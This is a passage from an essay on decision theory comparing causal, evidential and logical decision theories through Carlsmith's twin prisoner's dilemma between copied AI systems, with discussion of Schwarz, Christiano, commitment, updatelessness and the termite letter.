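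Carlsmith is persuaded to cooperate by an argument about the choice itself, which is as good after the copying as before. Cooperating does not strike him as an irrational act that it would be useful to be disposed towards, or as something one should commit to in advance however silly it will seem later. This implies that commitment is not the reason to cooperate. The causalist explained one-boxers' wealth as a reward for irrationality, but Carlsmith adds that nobody in this story is rewarding irrationality.

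He doesn't think the match has to be perfect. The copying might introduce small errors, or one system might wear a blue hat and the other a red one. A light indicating "your copy has already chosen" could matter more if only one system sees it, because that system might then reason differently. How closely the two would still match is then an empirical question.

### Varying the match and the commitment separately

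One can test the roles of the match and the commitment by changing one and keeping the other fixed. An agent that becomes a Son-of-CDT agent on Tuesday will cooperate on Friday with a twin copied on Wednesday, but defect against one copied on Monday. This difference is due only to the date of copying, since in both cases the players are certain to match and the same outcomes are open to them.

Now suppose the agent has bound itself to cooperate whatever happens, but a coin toss decides the other player's move. The agent still cooperates, even though nothing about the other player depends on the agent's choice or policy. The figures below illustrate this case with the same payoffs.

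| Agent | Against a perfect twin | Against a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Bound to cooperate unconditionally | Cooperates, gets $1,000,000 | Cooperates, expects $500,000 |
| Uncommitted, follows CDT | Defects, gets $1,000 | Defects, expects $501,000 |
| Uncommitted, follows EDT or LDT | Cooperates, gets $1,000,000 | Defects, expects $501,000 |

Cooperators do well against a twin whether or not they have committed, and committing to cooperate against the coin wastes $1,000. Cooperators therefore end up richer because the twin's choice matches theirs. The commitment explains why an agent that started with CDT cooperates at all. If the agent is copied after it commits, that single commitment makes both players cooperate.

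This doesn't prove that the match is a *reason* to cooperate. In the smoking lesion case, a correlation explains why people who abstain live longer, but CDT and LDT agents both smoke. A causalist can treat the Monday copy the same way. Agents with cooperative copies get $1,000,000, but on her view an agent can't acquire such a copy by cooperating.

Carlsmith distinguishes the two cases by imagining what happens when someone practises them, an idea he takes from Gary Drescher. Suppose a player practises Newcomb's problem with play money as often as she likes. However she reaches her decision, the closed box is full when she one-boxes and empty when she two-boxes, and she soon feels that she can decide what it contains. The lesion case is harder to practise. Suppose that half the population has the lesion and she abstains a million times in a row. If the correlation held, she would never have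 the lesion, even though the rate is supposed to be fixed at one half. Either the correlation breaks down when people experiment freely, or she controls the rate after all, in which case abstaining looks less foolish.

This test favours cooperation between deterministic twins. Carlsmith concedes that it gives weaker support in less exact cases, because small psychological differences might soon make two people's choices diverge in the practice rounds. If their choices would still match when real money was at stake, he thinks they should cooperate anyway.

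### Schwarz's defence of causal decision theory

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which he had refereed for a journal. In his version of the twin dilemma, Twinky and her clone are prisoners who care only about their own sentences, and confessing counts as defecting.

Schwarz says that Twinky should confess. He grants that people who stay silent fare better, since their twins stay silent too, and that she would be better off if she were irrational and always had been. On this view, she could have had a good reason to make herself into someone who stays silent, but she has no reason to stay silent now. Joyce's Rachel and Parfit's "rational irrationality" similarly separate the act from the disposition.

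Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face such a threat again. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers seldom target people they expect to refuse. Schwarz replies that this person *is* being blackmailed, so avoiding the threat is no longer an option. When a CDT agent and an FDT agent face the same threat, the CDT agent does far better. FDT agents may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer threats, but Schwarz prefers to compare results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to be in them. He admits that he can't prove this is the better test.

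In the twin dilemma, Schwarz's test compares players whose opponents make the same move, so the defector is always $1,000 ahead. But a perfect twin can never defect against a cooperator. A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that several of his cases become impossible if the predictions are certain to be right. Schwarz replies that he meant predictors who are reliable but fallible. This answers the objection for blackmail, but Carlsmith's twins cannot choose differently from each other. A causalist who defends defection there has to hold the copy's choice fixed even when the resulting combination of choices is impossible.

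Schwarz describes a case in which FDT agents do worse than CDT agents. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather live miserably than not exist. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his position has no children and a better life. The father is in effect a twin who chose a generation earlier. Anyone who says that a match with a twin's decision always gives a reason to act must explain why it doesn't here. An evidentialist can answer that the man already knows he exists, so his choice gives him no evidence about whether he does.

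Schwarz proposes a different way to get cooperation: build CDT agents who care about others. If Twinky cared as much about her clone's sentence as her own, she would have a causal reason to stay silent, like the twins who want to increase their joint payoff. Such an agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

This may be good advice for someone designing an agent, but it doesn't settle what Carlsmith's twins should do, because each wants money only for itself, and changing their goals would change the game.

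### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

The researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes three reasons to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, setting aside advance commitments. He imagines two civilisations that see each other once through a wormhole and will never meet again. Each civilisation picks one player. A player who cooperates runs a 1 per cent risk of dying, and a player who defects exposes the other to a 2 per cent risk.

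His three reasons are kindness, correlation and reciprocity. Let K measure how much a player values the other's survival compared with her own. Let C be the amount by which her cooperating raises the probability that the other cooperates, simply because they decide in similar ways. Let R be the further increase that arises because the other player predicts her choice and responds to the prediction. Both C and R are differences in conditional probability, so they measure what her choice is evidence for. In a simplified model, she should cooperate when

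K + C + R > 0.5

because cooperating costs her half as much as the other player's cooperation would gain her. A player with K at 0.1, C at 0.2 and R at 0.25 should therefore cooperate, although none of these would be enough alone. With the dollar payoffs of the twin dilemma, the sum would only have to exceed 0.001.

For Carlsmith's twins, K is 0 and C is 1. They don't need to predict each other. Christiano thinks C is very hard to estimate between strangers and may be tiny, because each player has already learned much of what she could learn from her own choice, for instance by watching other people play.

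A CDT agent gives no weight to C and usually none to R, but it can sometimes get the benefits of both by committing. Installing a policy before the agent is copied has the same effect as a high C, and letting the other player read the policy has the same effect as a high R. Commitment cannot replace C when the copy already exists, or R when the other player's prediction is based on old data.

Kind agents can cooperate without a commitment, but a selfish agent could also make its successor kind before it is copied, instead of giving it a rule about cooperation. Both players would then care about each other and cooperate. However, a successor with general goodwill towards its copies would also cooperate with a copy made before the change. By the designer's selfish standard, this would waste $1,000, so the designer would limit the kindness to copies made afterwards. The successor's concern for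 others would then have the same cutoff as Son-of-CDT's cooperation.

### Choosing a policy and ignoring an observation

An agent that wants to act as it would have committed to act must change its reasoning in two ways. MacDermott and colleagues separate these changes using mechanised causal graphs, which have two layers. The lower layer contains ordinary events, such as the agent's decision, the prediction and the payoff. The upper layer contains a mechanism for each event, which determines how that event depends on its causes. The mechanism for the decision is the agent's decision rule.

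In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision rule to the decision and, through the predictor's mechanism, to the prediction. The decision and the prediction together determine the payoff. A CDT agent intervenes on the decision, which cuts its link with the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. An EDT agent conditions on the decision, then infers the rule from the decision and the prediction from the rule. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

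Choosing a rule is not enough. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, has filled the second box if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes and can expect about $11,000. If they could commit beforehand to one-boxing when the box is full, they could expect $990,010. An agent that chooses a rule after taking into account that the box is full gains nothing, because it treats the prediction as known. The agent must also be updateless, which means evaluating the rule as though it had not seen the box. MacDermott and colleagues use this distinction to sort six theories.

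| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| FDT that takes observations into account | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Ignoring observations changes the answer in the transparent-boxes case for all three kinds of theory, but not in the twins case. The answer there depends on whether the agent links its own rule to its copy's, either as evidence or as the output of the same computation. Someone can therefore accept Carlsmith's argument about twins and still take both transparent boxes.

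Many people would want to distinguish the two, because ignoring what one can see can mean knowingly choosing the worse option. William MacAskill has proposed a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows for certain what each option will yield should never choose the worse one. One-boxing when both boxes are visibly full violates this principle, but cooperating with a twin doesn't, since neither player knows what the other will do.

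A variant of MacAskill's Bomb case shows how much an agent can lose by following FDT. The agent must choose between two boxes and can see what each contains. The left-hand box holds a live bomb, and the right-hand one will cover her house in glitter that takes hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor, wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there if it expected her to choose the right-hand box on seeing a bomb. An agent who would choose the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb almost always finds it empty and has nothing to clean. If she thinks avoiding the cleanup is worth a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, FDT tells her to choose the left-hand box even though she can see the bomb in it.

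### Logical decision theory as a theory of commitment

Elias Schmied offers a way to accept such recommendations without calling them rational choices. Everyone agrees that an agent should commit beforehand to refusing a blackmailer who can predict her. Schmied suggests generalising this into a single "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to.

On this reading, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and what Schmied calls commitment theory is about how an agent should bind her future self, sometimes to irrational choices. CDT and LDT would then be answers to different questions, and an agent could follow LDT's recommendations without believing that she controls the past. She would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker out of something like loyalty to her earlier self.

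In his sequence of posts *Decision theory and metaphysics*, Schmied treats commitment theory as the right starting point but argues that the full theory needs metaphysical claims, which he thinks are true. When a reader of his blog wrote that the rational algorithm to choose does not output the rational act, Schmied disagreed. He believes that the act itself is correct, as proponents of LDT say, but that they have not properly explained why. A reader of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* raised a similar objection to its proposal, arguing that what "rational" means matters more than making LDT's advice easier to accept, and that one shouldn't concede the word before ruling out a more elegant account of it.

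The commitment reading suits blackmail and the hitchhiker, where everyone agrees on what the agent should have committed to. It also requires that people can bind themselves by making up their minds. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines several arguments that a rational agent can keep to a plan against her present preferences. Some are about when it is rational not to reconsider a plan. In others, an act is defended because it follows from a beneficial way of deliberating.

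Carlsmith's twins are a harder case for this reading. Schmied thinks the cutoff hardly matters to humans, since nobody has modelled their earlier selves closely enough to exploit it. But a copied AI system has a perfect model of its earlier self on another machine. It can make the great commitment on Friday, and its copy will too, but it must still work out whether it would have been good to commit to cooperating. It would have been if the system counts the match between its commitment and its copy's, but not if it counts only what its own commitment causes. Schmied treats the choice between these ways of counting as a question for decision theory, not commitment theory, so the commitment reading doesn't settle the dispute about unprepared twins.

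Carlsmith, too, suspects that some of these disputes are verbal. All sides agree that the hitchhiker should become someone who pays, and he doubts that much depends on whether we then call the payment rational. He is less inclined to call the dispute about perfect twins verbal. A causalist and a logical decision theorist who had no chance to commit beforehand press different buttons, and they would still do so if they agreed on how to use the word "rational".

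### One principle for the agent and its successor

Logical decision theorists say the reason to cooperate is that the agent's algorithm determines what both twins do. They apply the same principle to choosing how to act now and what successor to build. Arbital's editors contrast this with Son-of-CDT, which treats two equally reliable correlations differently depending on when they formed. They compare it to a theory of evidence that recommends ordinary scientific reasoning, except that one should always believe Fred from accounting.

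They admit that consistency alone doesn't make a principle correct. An agent that always chose the alphabetically first option would choose to keep that rule, since "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before "Causal" and "Logical". So they also argue that LDT agents get better results in a wider class of problems. Another argument is that no rule for imagining the consequences of an act has special authority. The world in which the agent acted otherwise doesn't exist, so nobody can inspect it to see whether CDT or LDT describes it correctly.

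But LDT still needs its own rule, and its supporters don't have a complete one. Arbital describes two partial methods. One adds logical facts to a causal diagram, but it may not handle anything more complicated than the exact same algorithm running in two places. The other derives consequences by formal proof and gives odd results in some cases.

Schwarz explains why the gap might be hard to fill. To evaluate an act that FDT does not recommend, an FDT agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. Mathematicians also make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. An agent who reasoned this way would have to conclude that the closed box was empty, that it held $1,000,000, and that it held a round square. If she blocks some of these inferences, her degrees of belief may no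 longer obey the laws of probability. Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output for one problem should change the outputs for others.

He suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This could be true without any change to mathematics. But it isn't directly about a twin, so we would still have to decide whether to hold the twin's choice fixed.

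*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that the usual version of FDT does not ensure cooperation between agents whose algorithms are similar but not identical. It recommends replacing logical counterfactuals with conditional probabilities, so that the agent asks what her algorithm's output would be evidence for. On that version, the LDT agent's reason to cooperate would be much closer to the evidentialist's.

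### The termite letter

For evidentialists such as Arif Ahmed, the match itself is the reason to cooperate with a twin, and it doesn't matter when the match formed or whether anyone made a commitment. They also don't need a theory of impossible suppositions, since ordinary conditional probability is enough. But the same reasoning can lead an agent to pay for good news.

In Arbital's termite case, the owner of an apartment complex receives a letter from someone known to be truthful and very good at predicting people. The sender asks for $1,000 and says that either the building has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to deal with, or the sender predicted that the owner would pay, but not both. An EDT agent reasons that if she pays, the building almost certainly has no termites, and that if she refuses, it almost certainly has them. She therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether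 the building has termites.

Suppose that 1 per cent of buildings have termites and the sender is never wrong. Owners who would pay get the letter only when their buildings are sound, and owners who would refuse get it only when theirs are infested. Counting the cost of termites, the average owner who would pay loses

0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

and the average owner who would refuse loses $10,000. A willingness to pay brings more letters and no fewer termites. CDT and LDT agents both refuse.

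Before any letter arrives, an EDT agent would also commit to refusing, but once she is holding it, she wants to pay. This is the same kind of inconsistency over time that leads CDT agents to build successors unlike themselves, although the match with a twin never causes it in her.

Carlsmith considers this the most damaging counterexample to EDT, but he is unsure exactly what is wrong with paying. Newcomb's problem also involves trying to influence something already settled, so that alone doesn't seem to explain it. He imagines a version in which everyone gets letters demanding payment equally often and only those who refuse get termites. EDT agents would then pay each time and stay free of termites, and paying seems more reasonable to him. He suspects that paying is a mistake in the original case because it attracts letters.

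Evidentialists sometimes defend their theory against such cases by saying that an agent can already learn the news from her own motives. If a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, someone who notices the desire already has the evidence that she has the lesion, so she may as well smoke. Carlsmith points out that this "tickle defence" could also undermine EDT's case for cooperating with a twin. If an agent always noticed everything that influenced her choice, she might learn nothing new about her twin by choosing. An EDT agent might then defect, and EDT would lose much of its appeal for Carlsmith. The defence doesn't help much with the letter anyway, since he thinks an agent with perfect insight into her own motives would face the same problem.

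Updateless EDT avoids paying by evaluating policies as though the letter had not arrived. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and it doesn't need an account of logical causation. But an updateless agent must decide how much of what she has observed to ignore.

### From which earlier standpoint

For the termite letter, the obvious standpoint is the moment before it arrived, but Carlsmith doubts that there is always an obvious choice. If an agent should act on the policy she would once have adopted, she might have to use the one she would have chosen as a child, when she understood much less about the world and may have believed in a religion she now rejects. If we instead imagine a child with an adult's knowledge, she would have to lack some of it, such as what is in the boxes, and keep the rest. Perhaps no real person has ever known exactly the right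 combination of facts.

Going back further doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines a soul that has yet to enter any world and may not even know basic logic. What policy it would choose for Parfit's hitchhiker is unclear. It might pay the driver, or it might refuse ever to get into his car, to discourage its younger self from wandering into deserts. It might even burn itself as an offering to the average of all logically impossible gods. The agent also can't reject a strange policy because it is certain to give her a worse payoff, since she has already agreed to accept a payoff she knows will be worse.

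If Carlsmith's twins evaluated policies by their causal effects, their choice would also depend on the standpoint they took. They would favour cooperation from Sunday, before the copying, and defection from Tuesday, after it. If each twin asks on Friday what it would have committed to, it gets a different answer for each day, and it could not have made a commitment on either.

An evidentialist who takes the match between the twins into account avoids this difficulty, because she favours cooperation whichever day she evaluates it from. So does a logical decision theorist, if she can justify treating the two programs as one computation. A causalist who evaluates the choice as of Sunday needs some other reason to prefer that standpoint. If the authorities copied the system before first switching it on, it had no earlier standpoint of its own, and the causalist would have to imagine one.
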